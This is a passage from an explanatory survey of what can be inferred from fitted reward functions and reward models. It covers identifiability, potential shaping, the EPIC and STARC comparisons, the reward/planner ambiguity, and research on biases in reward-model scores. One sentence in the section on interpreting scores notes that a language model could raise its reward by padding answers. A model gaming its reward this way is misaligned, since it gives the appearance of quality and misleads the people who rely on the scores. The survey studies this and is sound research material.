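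A model can pass these tests with incorrect answers. If we multiplied all of Claude Sonnet 5's valuations by ten, its demand would still fall with price and it would still value larger improvements more. Its actual valuations average about four times those of the people surveyed, and we can't tell from these tests which are closer to what cleaner water is worth to a household. A model could also pass by using a rule of thumb, such as taking a fixed share of income and reducing it for distance, without considering anything else about the river.

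The same limit applies to GPT-5.1's views on teaching, where its consistency does not settle which view is right. Its preferences were consistent even on whether an AI tutor should respond to pupils' emotions, which it favoured. Autenrieth's experts were split: 6% wanted the tutor to give emotional support itself, 47% wanted it to notice stress and refer the pupil to a person, and 47% thought both were appropriate.

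## Which parts of a fitted reward function carry information?

A fitting program returns a number for every option or step, including numbers that the data don't determine. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. For example, choices between two options identify the gap between their utilities, but not the level of either one. More data of the same kind doesn't help with an unidentifiable quantity, so the observer needs a different kind of data or an assumption.

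To predict what the same people will do in the same circumstances, it is enough to copy their past behaviour. The ambiguities below matter when someone applies the numbers to a new situation, or reads them as an account of what the agent wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example of a new situation from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past sales could not show how buyers would react to a lower one, so economists estimated buyers' preferences and used them to calculate what would happen under other tax rates.

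### Scores for answers to different requests

A reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same request, and only the gap between their scores affects its predictions. We can therefore add any constant to the scores of all answers to one request, and a different constant for another request, without changing the fit.

Suppose two answers to a tax question score 3 and 1, and two limericks score −2 and −4. If we subtract 5 from both tax scores and add 5 to both limerick scores, both limericks outscore both tax answers, but the model still predicts every comparison equally well because no labeller compared a limerick with a tax answer. Training on one request also affects the network's scores for others, so the network still produces a particular overall level for each request's scores, but that level doesn't come from anyone's judgement.

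Average rewards can be compared between two language models that answered the same requests. If a new model's answers to a thousand requests score 0.5 higher on average than an old model's answers to those requests, the unknown constants cancel out of the difference. They don't cancel if the two models answered different requests.

### Strength of preference and noise in choosing

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that, like the Thurstonian model, give each answer a mean utility $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their means divided by $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, so multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by ten doesn't change it. For example, a gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives 76%, and so does a gap of 10 with standard deviations of 10.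 If someone picks tea over coffee 76% of the time, that rate alone therefore doesn't show how strongly they prefer tea, because a strong preference with careless choices can produce the same rate as a weak preference with careful ones.

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of the noise in advance instead of estimating it. If ten labellers split six to four between two answers, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.41, whether all ten found the answers almost equally good or six strongly preferred one and four strongly preferred the other.

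The same ambiguity affects rewards inferred from sequences of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers inferred preferences among restaurants from simulated diners' paths. One conclusion was that the diner either made very noisy choices or failed to foresee temptation on the way. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that very noisy choices look just like choices between restaurants that the diner values almost equally.

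Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add absolute judgements, which they call anchors. Each answer in an extra dataset has two labels, which record whether its utility reaches a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. If the answer clears the bars with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution equals those probabilities. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

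For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has a mean and standard deviation that are both about 1. An answer that clears them 69% and 50% of the time also has a mean of about 1, but its standard deviation is about 2. People comparing the two answers directly would split evenly, and that comparison alone would not show that opinions of the second answer vary twice as much.

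With these labels, Fang and colleagues' reward models and the language models trained with them did better on four datasets with many split votes. However, the unit still depends on the numbers we assign to the bars. If we relabel the high bar as 10 instead of 1, every mean and standard deviation in this example becomes ten times as large.

The meaning of clearing a bar is also unclear. Existing datasets seldom record whether an answer clears a bar, so Fang and colleagues generated these labels from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges, and put the bars at chosen percentiles of those scores. Clearing the high bar therefore means scoring well compared with the other answers in the dataset, which may all be bad. A reward model also gives an answer the same score every time, so its labels contain none of the variation between people that $s$ is supposed to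 measure. Asking people a question with a definite meaning, such as whether they would send the answer to a customer, would avoid both problems but cost more.

### Potential shaping

Rewards for behaviour over time have a further ambiguity. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. (This $\Phi$ is unrelated to the one in the Thurstonian formula.) Potential shaping replaces the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

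$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. On each step, the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping does not change which policies are best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why by adding up the extra payments over $T$ steps:

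$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \dots + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials between the start and the end cancel in this sum because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

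Suppose a walker goes from the start to a middle state, and from there either reaches the goal or quits. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. We give the middle state a potential of 12 and every other state a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | +12 − 0 | 12 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | +0 − 12 | −2 |
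| Middle to quitting | 0 | +0 − 12 | −12 |

The total for reaching the goal is still 10. But anyone who reads the new rewards one step at a time will conclude that the walker loves setting out and hates arriving. The −2 looks like a penalty, but quitting from the same state now costs 12, so going on is still better by 10. (Without discounting, the last potential doesn't fade away, so the goal and quitting need the same potential. Otherwise shaping could change the choice between them.)

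The same holds for agents that choose noisily. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves it for the model behind maximum-entropy IRL. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by that state's potential. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between actions in the same state, so they don't change. Kang also presents the converse, which the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 for an equivalent model. If two reward functions give the same choice probabilities, with the same transition probabilities and discount factor, they differ only by potential shaping.

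Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can pick any long-run value for each state and still find a reward function that produces the observed behaviour. In a town with 500 junctions and three streets leading out of each, a full reward function has 1,500 numbers. Behaviour determines 1,000 combinations of them and leaves 500 free, one for each junction. It shows how much better each action is than the others in the same state, counting everything that follows, but not how much of that advantage comes at once and how much comes later.

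If an action's result is uncertain, its reward can also vary with the result without affecting behaviour, as long as the average reward stays the same. Suppose a shortcut has a gate that is locked half the time. A reward of 4 when the gate is open and −4 when it is locked averages 0, so it leads to the same choices as a reward of 0 either way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the complete result for a known environment. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if we can turn one into the other by potential shaping, redistributing rewards between results in this way, and multiplying by a positive constant.

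An observer who sees only an agent's best policy does not learn the agent's full ranking of states. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent goes there and seems to have learned the right preferences. If the way to A is blocked, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

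Shaping doesn't matter for some uses of a fitted reward function. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned a reward function from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Ranking routes between the same two places requires only each route's total reward. Without discounting, shaping changes all of those totals by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

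### Fixing the potential

Economists usually deal with shaping by assuming a value for the reward of one action in every state. Kang gives the example of John Rust's research on when a bus company replaces engines, where that action is replacing the engine. In the walking example, we could assume that the reward for quitting is always 0, which would turn the shaped rewards of 12, −2 and −12 back into 0, 10 and 0. Kang stresses that this is a normalisation, meaning it can't conflict with any observed behaviour. But if quitting halfway really has a reward of −12 because it embarrasses the walker, the assumption gives the wrong rewards, and we could never discover the mistake from the walker's choices.

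Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the potential instead. In adversarial IRL, one network is trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a program's imitation of it, and its score has separate terms for the reward and the potential. Kang shows that the method separates the two correctly if the reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic results, the data cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

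A more direct remedy is to observe agents with the same reward function in more than one environment. Rolland and colleagues consider two experts whose environments have different transition probabilities, or who discount the future differently. Each expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, so with $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns. Because the experts share a reward function, each state and action gives a linear equation in these unknowns. The reward function is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank $2|S| - 1$, which leaves one degree of freedom for the constant.

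A second environment helps only because Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward depends on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Without this assumption, a second environment could not rule out a shaped reward, because potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Suppose a landslide now sends the walker back to the start after each attempt to set out. If we attach the shaped reward of 12 to the action of setting out, our model predicts that the walker will set out again and again to collect another 12. That prediction is wrong if the walker gives up. If we instead attach the 12 to the move from start to middle, as the shaping formula does, returning to the start gives a reward of 0 and the model makes no such prediction.

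Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments will identify the reward function if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state, such as the weather or stock prices. A commuter may hate rain, but her choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so a reward function that subtracts 5 on every rainy day predicts the same routes as one that doesn't. Comparing experts across environments also requires that they have the same reward function. Two commuters who take different routes through different towns may just have different tastes.

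Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. This helps only if the features vary separately. For the pedestrian whose busy roads were also the noisy ones, we can move weight from one feature to the other without changing any prediction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure errors in the weights by how much they affect the fit. They prove that this squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded paths. In the road example, the guarantee covers the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between noise and traffic, because the division doesn't affect the fit however many paths we record.

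We often don't need full identification. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward function that fits two experts will produce the best policy in a third environment, even if it isn't the experts' true reward function. That would be enough for an economist who wants to predict the effect of one particular tax.

### Comparing two reward functions

Many different reward functions are equivalent, so we can't compare two of them by subtracting their numbers. Multiplying a reward function by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the best policies the same. Skalse and colleagues point out that two functions can also have nearly equal numbers but rank policies in opposite orders, as when one function's rewards are tiny and the other's are the same with the signs reversed.

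Gleave and colleagues' solution is a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function into a standard form that is the same for every choice of potential:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state that we draw independently from distributions we choose. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the next state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state, and subtracts the discounted overall average. A potential of 12 in the middle state lowers the reward for every move out of it by 12, so subtracting the average reward for leaving that state adds the 12 back.

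We can check this on the walking example by giving its four states equal weight and setting the original reward for every other move to 0. The original and shaped rewards then have the same standard form, with values of about 1.9 for setting out, 6.9 for reaching the goal and −3.1 for quitting. Reaching the goal still scores 10 more than quitting.

EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward function instead of the other. The limit applies even in new environments, as long as the comparison gave enough weight to the moves that the best policies make there.

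The standard form includes moves that never happen, such as going from the goal back to the start. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function has not been trained on such moves, so its values for them may be inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues argue instead that EPIC's guarantee covers only best policies and measures losses in the wrong way, and that under their own definition a small EPIC distance guarantees nothing. Their STARC distances also standardise rewards that vary with the result of an action. A small STARC distance guarantees that little can go wrong, and a large one guarantees that something can.

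Calculating a STARC distance, however, requires the environment's transition probabilities. EPIC is designed not to need them, because a robot may end up somewhere its designers never tested it. STARC therefore seems better for a known environment, and EPIC for one that may change.

Both methods also need a second reward function for comparison, and the true one is known only in artificial tests. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models that come from different methods or data, and putting more trust in larger groups that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the models all learned from the same labellers, who may have followed the same misguided instruction.

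### A goal and a way of pursuing it

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues its reward competently, apart from some noise. Mindermann and Armstrong drop this assumption in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, habits and biases. Behaviour shows only the policy $\pi = p(R)$, which combines the two.

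Imagine a chess player who loses every game. Here are four explanations that fit all of the player's moves.

| What the player wants | How the player pursues it |
|---|---|
| To win | Plays badly |
| To lose | Plays brilliantly |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| To make exactly these moves | Does whatever pays most at once |

Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. The most troubling case is the reversed sign. An agent that perfectly maximises $R$ and an agent that perfectly minimises $-R$ do the same thing in every state of every environment, so watching them in more environments will not tell them apart.

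To see how much harm the wrong sign can do, suppose the best possible policy earns 10 under $R$ and the worst earns −10. An assistant that cannot tell $R$ from $-R$ adopts a policy that earns $v$ under $R$. Its loss, compared with the best policy, is $10 - v$ if $R$ is right and $10 + v$ if $-R$ is right. These add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in general that, whatever policy the assistant adopts, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

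Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The "fixed habit" explanation is about as simple as any explanation can be, because it adds to the policy only a reward of 0 for everything and an instruction to ignore the reward. Reversing both signs adds only two short instructions, so "wants to lose and plays brilliantly" is about as simple as "wants to win and plays badly".

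A realistic explanation of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of those people would have to include that difference. Mindermann and Armstrong support the claim about length with examples and call it a conjecture. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is very short. But choosing that language would require already knowing which explanation is right.

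Their own remedy is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational. We make them all the time. Almost everyone would assume that the chess player wants to win, and Mindermann and Armstrong take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. The methods in the previous section also rely on normative assumptions. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that people tend towards higher rewards, and Abels and colleagues allow for short-sightedness and repetition but not for a systematic preference for the worse option. Preferences could be inferred fairly well in the restaurant experiment because it considered only six types of planner, none of which represented someone trying to do badly.

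People don't always agree about what is rational. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lottery puzzle. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. We will fit one utility function if we treat the usual choices in that puzzle as mistakes and another if we treat them as expressing a real dislike of risk, and we can't tell from the choices alone which is right. Since we can't avoid such assumptions, it seems best to state them, so that others can see how much of the result depends on them.

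The theorem also applies only to evidence from behaviour. If we read a chess program's code and find one part that scores positions and another that picks the highest-scoring move, we have good reason to say that the program maximises the score. Gilg and colleagues changed a language model's choices by altering its internal activations, which is a step towards this kind of evidence. With the chess program, we would still be assuming that the scoring part deserves to be called its goal, but that is a much smaller assumption than we would need to infer the goal from its moves.

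### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer can keep all the reward functions that fit the data, rather than pick one, and look for conclusions they share. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops a method for this. In its example, a simulated person values balls, squares and triangles on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The program has to work out how much more total reward she gets from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the program has only six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons.

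Among the reward functions that fit this feedback, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The program reports the midpoint, 0.20, which is off by at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward function that fits could give an error of up to 1.64, so reporting the midpoint usefully halves the worst possible error. But the range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the feedback doesn't determine which way of steering the person prefers, and the positive midpoint doesn't show that she prefers steering right.

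The range also depends on how competent we assume the person to be. Lazzati and Metelli's method needs a limit on how far each demonstration may fall short of the best possible behaviour, because without one a demonstration would rule out nothing.

Even a hand-written reward function may leave open what its designer wants in some situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. Her reward function has no sensible value for lava, so when the robot later meets lava, it drives into it.

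Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward function as evidence about the one she intended. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour that she would rate highly in the environments she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights she wrote and $w^*$ for those she intended,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)]},$$

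where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the path $\xi$ that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is how good we assume she is at writing reward functions. There was no lava in training, so the weights she wrote would have worked equally well whether she meant to forbid lava, ignore it or reward it. All three remain possible. A robot that chooses a path that does well even under unfavourable possibilities will drive around the lava, as it did in their simulations.

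The same caution has a drawback, because the robot would also drive around a new footbridge. It has learned only that the engineer's instructions don't cover unfamiliar ground, so it has to ask her whether she would want it to use the bridge.

### Which statements survive

The table lists common kinds of statements about a fitted reward function. Every row except the last assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently, apart from noise.

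| Statement | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| Labellers prefer this answer to that answer to the same request | Yes |
| This tax answer is better than that limerick | No, because nobody compared answers to different requests |
| One gap in utility is twice as large as another | Only if the assumed formula for the noise is right |
| The agent cares strongly about the choice | No, unless something else shows how noisy its choices are |
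| In this state, going on is better than quitting | Yes, counting everything that follows |
| The agent dislikes reaching the goal, because that step has a reward of −2 | No, because a potential can make any single step negative |
| This route has a higher total than another between the same places | Yes |
| The agent will behave in a certain way after the environment changes | Only if every reward function that fits predicts it |
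| Two reward functions lead to the same best policies | Yes, if their standard forms match up to a positive multiple |
| The agent wants $R$ and not $-R$ | Not from behaviour alone |

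## What can be learned from the scores of a reward model trained on human judgments?

Labellers' comparisons determine only the gaps between scores for answers to the same request, and even those gaps can be hard to interpret. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019 and scored eight answers with two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Here are seven of the answers.

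| Answer | Won a title in 2019? | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Five of these answers are correct, but Skywork scores Djokovic 18 points above Farah, and both models score Farah below Sock, who didn't win. Labellers may well slightly prefer a famous name, but under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 18 means they would choose Farah over Djokovic about once in 66 million comparisons.

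We also can't compare the two columns, because each model has its own arbitrary zero and the units differ. ArmoRM's developers multiplied its scores by a factor before putting them into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusted that factor from a starting value of 100. If it had stayed at 100, ArmoRM's gap of 0.052 between Djokovic and Farah would be a Bradley-Terry gap of 5.2.

Even models with the same training data give different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and found that the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. This means scores typically differed from their mean by about two points. Some of this variance may come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores, because the paper measured scores for single answers, not gaps between answers. *Helping or Herding?*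 (2023) proposes training each model so that the two scores in every comparison add up to roughly zero, which fixes the constant and allows several models' scores to be combined.

### Why did an answer get its score?

A single score doesn't show which features of an answer produced it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A language model trained on such scores could raise them by padding its answers, and nobody could tell from the total.

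Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be more thorough. *RATE* (2024) instead has a language model rewrite each answer to change one feature, then rewrite the result to change that feature back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. In one example, the original text started with a vowel, contained typing errors and scored −7.6. The first rewrite didn't start with a vowel and scored −5.6, but it also corrected the typing errors, so either change could have raised the score. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, without the errors, and still scored −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. Results from this method suggest that much of the apparent preference for long answers comes from other differences between long and short ones.

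We can also look at how the score changes from word to word, if the reward model was trained in a way that makes its scores meaningful partway through an answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained a model this way and used it to score answers to a question about the capital of Italy. In "It is Rome", the first two words lowered the score and "Rome" raised it sharply. When the answer then called Rome the City of Love, the score fell again. These changes show which words affect the score, but we still have to guess why.

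### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which language models process text, such as words, parts of words and pieces of computer code. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

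The average score for the tokens that all the models share ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another. That may reflect only different zero points and units, but the rankings also differed, even between two models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to violent words and slurs. The one built on Llama gave some of its highest scores to "freedom", "life" and "opportunity", and its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

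The models were also better at distinguishing among good answers than among bad ones. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are. For the "greatest thing" question, the scores of eight of the ten models changed more with the rating among positive words than among negative ones. For the "best thing", nine did. For the "worst thing", five of the ten were instead more sensitive to differences among negative words. They suggest that asking labellers which answer is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to distinguish bad answers from very bad ones. They didn't test this by training a model on judgments of which answer is worse.

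Many tokens, such as pieces of code, scored badly for both "best" and "worst". A few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both, although we might expect a good answer to one question to be a bad answer to its opposite. A high score can therefore mean that an answer is safe to give whatever the question is.

Common words also scored higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis while controlling for how positive each word is. The effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". So word frequency seems to affect scores for "worst" independently of positivity, whereas much of the effect for "best" may come from positive words being common. The researchers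 suspect that the reward models inherited the preference for common words from the language models they were built on, which had learned to predict likely text.

### Low scores for identity groups

In the Llama-based model from the pair above, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token, just above a piece of code. Christian and colleagues also used a search algorithm to find high- and low-scoring answers several tokens long. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers it found for both the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions.

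These groups score low as answers to both questions, which suggests that mentioning them is enough to lower the score. If the model rated the groups as bad, "Jews" should score well as an answer to the "worst thing" question. Christian and colleagues think that names of identity groups appear disproportionately often in the answers that labellers reject as unsafe, so reward models learn to penalise the names. This is plausible, but developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm it. If it is right, labellers trying to prevent hateful answers have produced a model that discourages any mention of the people they wanted to protect.

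*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found a similar side effect in longer answers. The reward models that most strongly avoided stereotypes scored even irrelevant answers above coherent ones that contained a stereotype. Leading models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but favoured gender and occupational ones, and these tendencies partly cancelled out in the overall bias score. A model's rank on standard benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias.

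### Comparison with a human ranking

Christian and colleagues compared the ten models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things with Wikipedia pages and choose which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons between more than 7,000 items. The site ranks the items from these comparisons using the Elo system from chess. The researchers had the reward models score the same items as answers to a prompt for the greatest "thing, person, or concept".

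They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ between two models was 0.55, so they agreed on about 78% of pairs. The average between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs, and individual models ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Agreement was weaker among the 100 items that people ranked lowest ($\tau = 0.08$) than among the 100 they ranked highest ($\tau = 0.19$). The table shows some of the larger differences.

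| Item | Human rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Five models put "Unconditional love" first. Another put "Sports bra" first, which is hard to explain as anybody's considered judgement.

The human ranking is a useful independent check, but differing from it doesn't make a model wrong. The site's users are volunteers, probably not a representative sample, and they saw pictures. They also answered a different question. Someone can rank breathing above imagination because we would die without it, and still think "breathing" is an odd answer when asked for the greatest thing ever. That may explain some of the differences, though it hardly seems enough to explain a drop of more than 6,000 places for "Black people".

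The one-token method has limits too. Labellers rarely compare one-word answers, let alone fragments of code, so many of these scores are extrapolations from very different text. Training penalises a language model for moving too far from its original version, so it may never produce the strangest high-scoring answers. Christian and colleagues didn't test how the patterns they found affect language models trained on the scores.

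### What the model brings from before the comparisons

Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the base model still influences the scores. They used ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma and reworded the earlier questions to make 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Psychologists had already compiled lists of words about agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family").

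For the positive questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. For the negative questions, both differences reversed, as we would expect if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. If the ranks are normally distributed, a difference of 0.4 means a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

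On average, the top ten answers from both Gemma-based and Llama-based models included more communion words than agency words, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. Their top ten averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models.

The researchers did the same with words about five moral concerns. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the question was about the worst thing. If a model gives higher scores to "obedience" as both the best and the worst thing, those scores don't show that it values obedience, so the evidence is clearer for agency, communion and care.

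To find out where the difference begins, Christian and colleagues looked at the base models. They found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words, even before the companies had trained them to follow instructions. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward function. If we start from a model that gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability $\pi_1(y \mid x)$, the reward that would turn it into a second model with probabilities $\pi_2$ is

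$$r(x,y) = c(x) + k \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)},$$

where $c(x)$ is an arbitrary constant for each request and $k$ is a positive scale. For example, if Gemma answers "freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 20%, turning Gemma into Llama requires a reward of $k \log 4$ for "freedom", or about $1.4k$, plus the constant.

This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. They compared seven Llama models with three Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap mostly grew with model size.

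### How much does more preference data help?

Ready-made reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same comparisons and training settings for both. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models on agency and communion words was widest early in training. It narrowed until about a third of the way through but never closed.

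With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from about 13,000 to 106,000. More comparisons made the final gap smaller, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. The choice of dataset made little difference.

That figure doesn't hold for every base model. The researchers also trained reward models on Alibaba's language model Qwen, which favoured communion words even more than Gemma did. After 100,000 comparisons, its gap from the other two remained. Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that group's training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, and may have preserved its biases too.

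A reward model's score therefore reflects both the labellers' preferences and the base model's tendencies. If a Gemma-based model scores "love" above "freedom", we can't conclude that the labellers preferred love, because the same comparisons might have produced the opposite ranking in a Llama-based model. The base model probably matters most for answers unlike any that the labellers compared, since the comparisons do least to correct its tendencies there. Even reward models with different base models may share a bias that no labeller holds, because base models are trained on much of the same text.

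Reward models can also pick up biases from the texts that labellers compare. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of the language model families that wrote many of the answers in common training data. An answer in a familiar style may therefore score higher, whatever its quality.

### Tracing a score through the network

With access to a reward model's internal numbers, researchers can try to find out how it calculates a score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a set of software tools for this. The network processes an answer in layers and ends with a list of numbers $h$, which has 4,096 entries in Skywork. The last step, called the reward head, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

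$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

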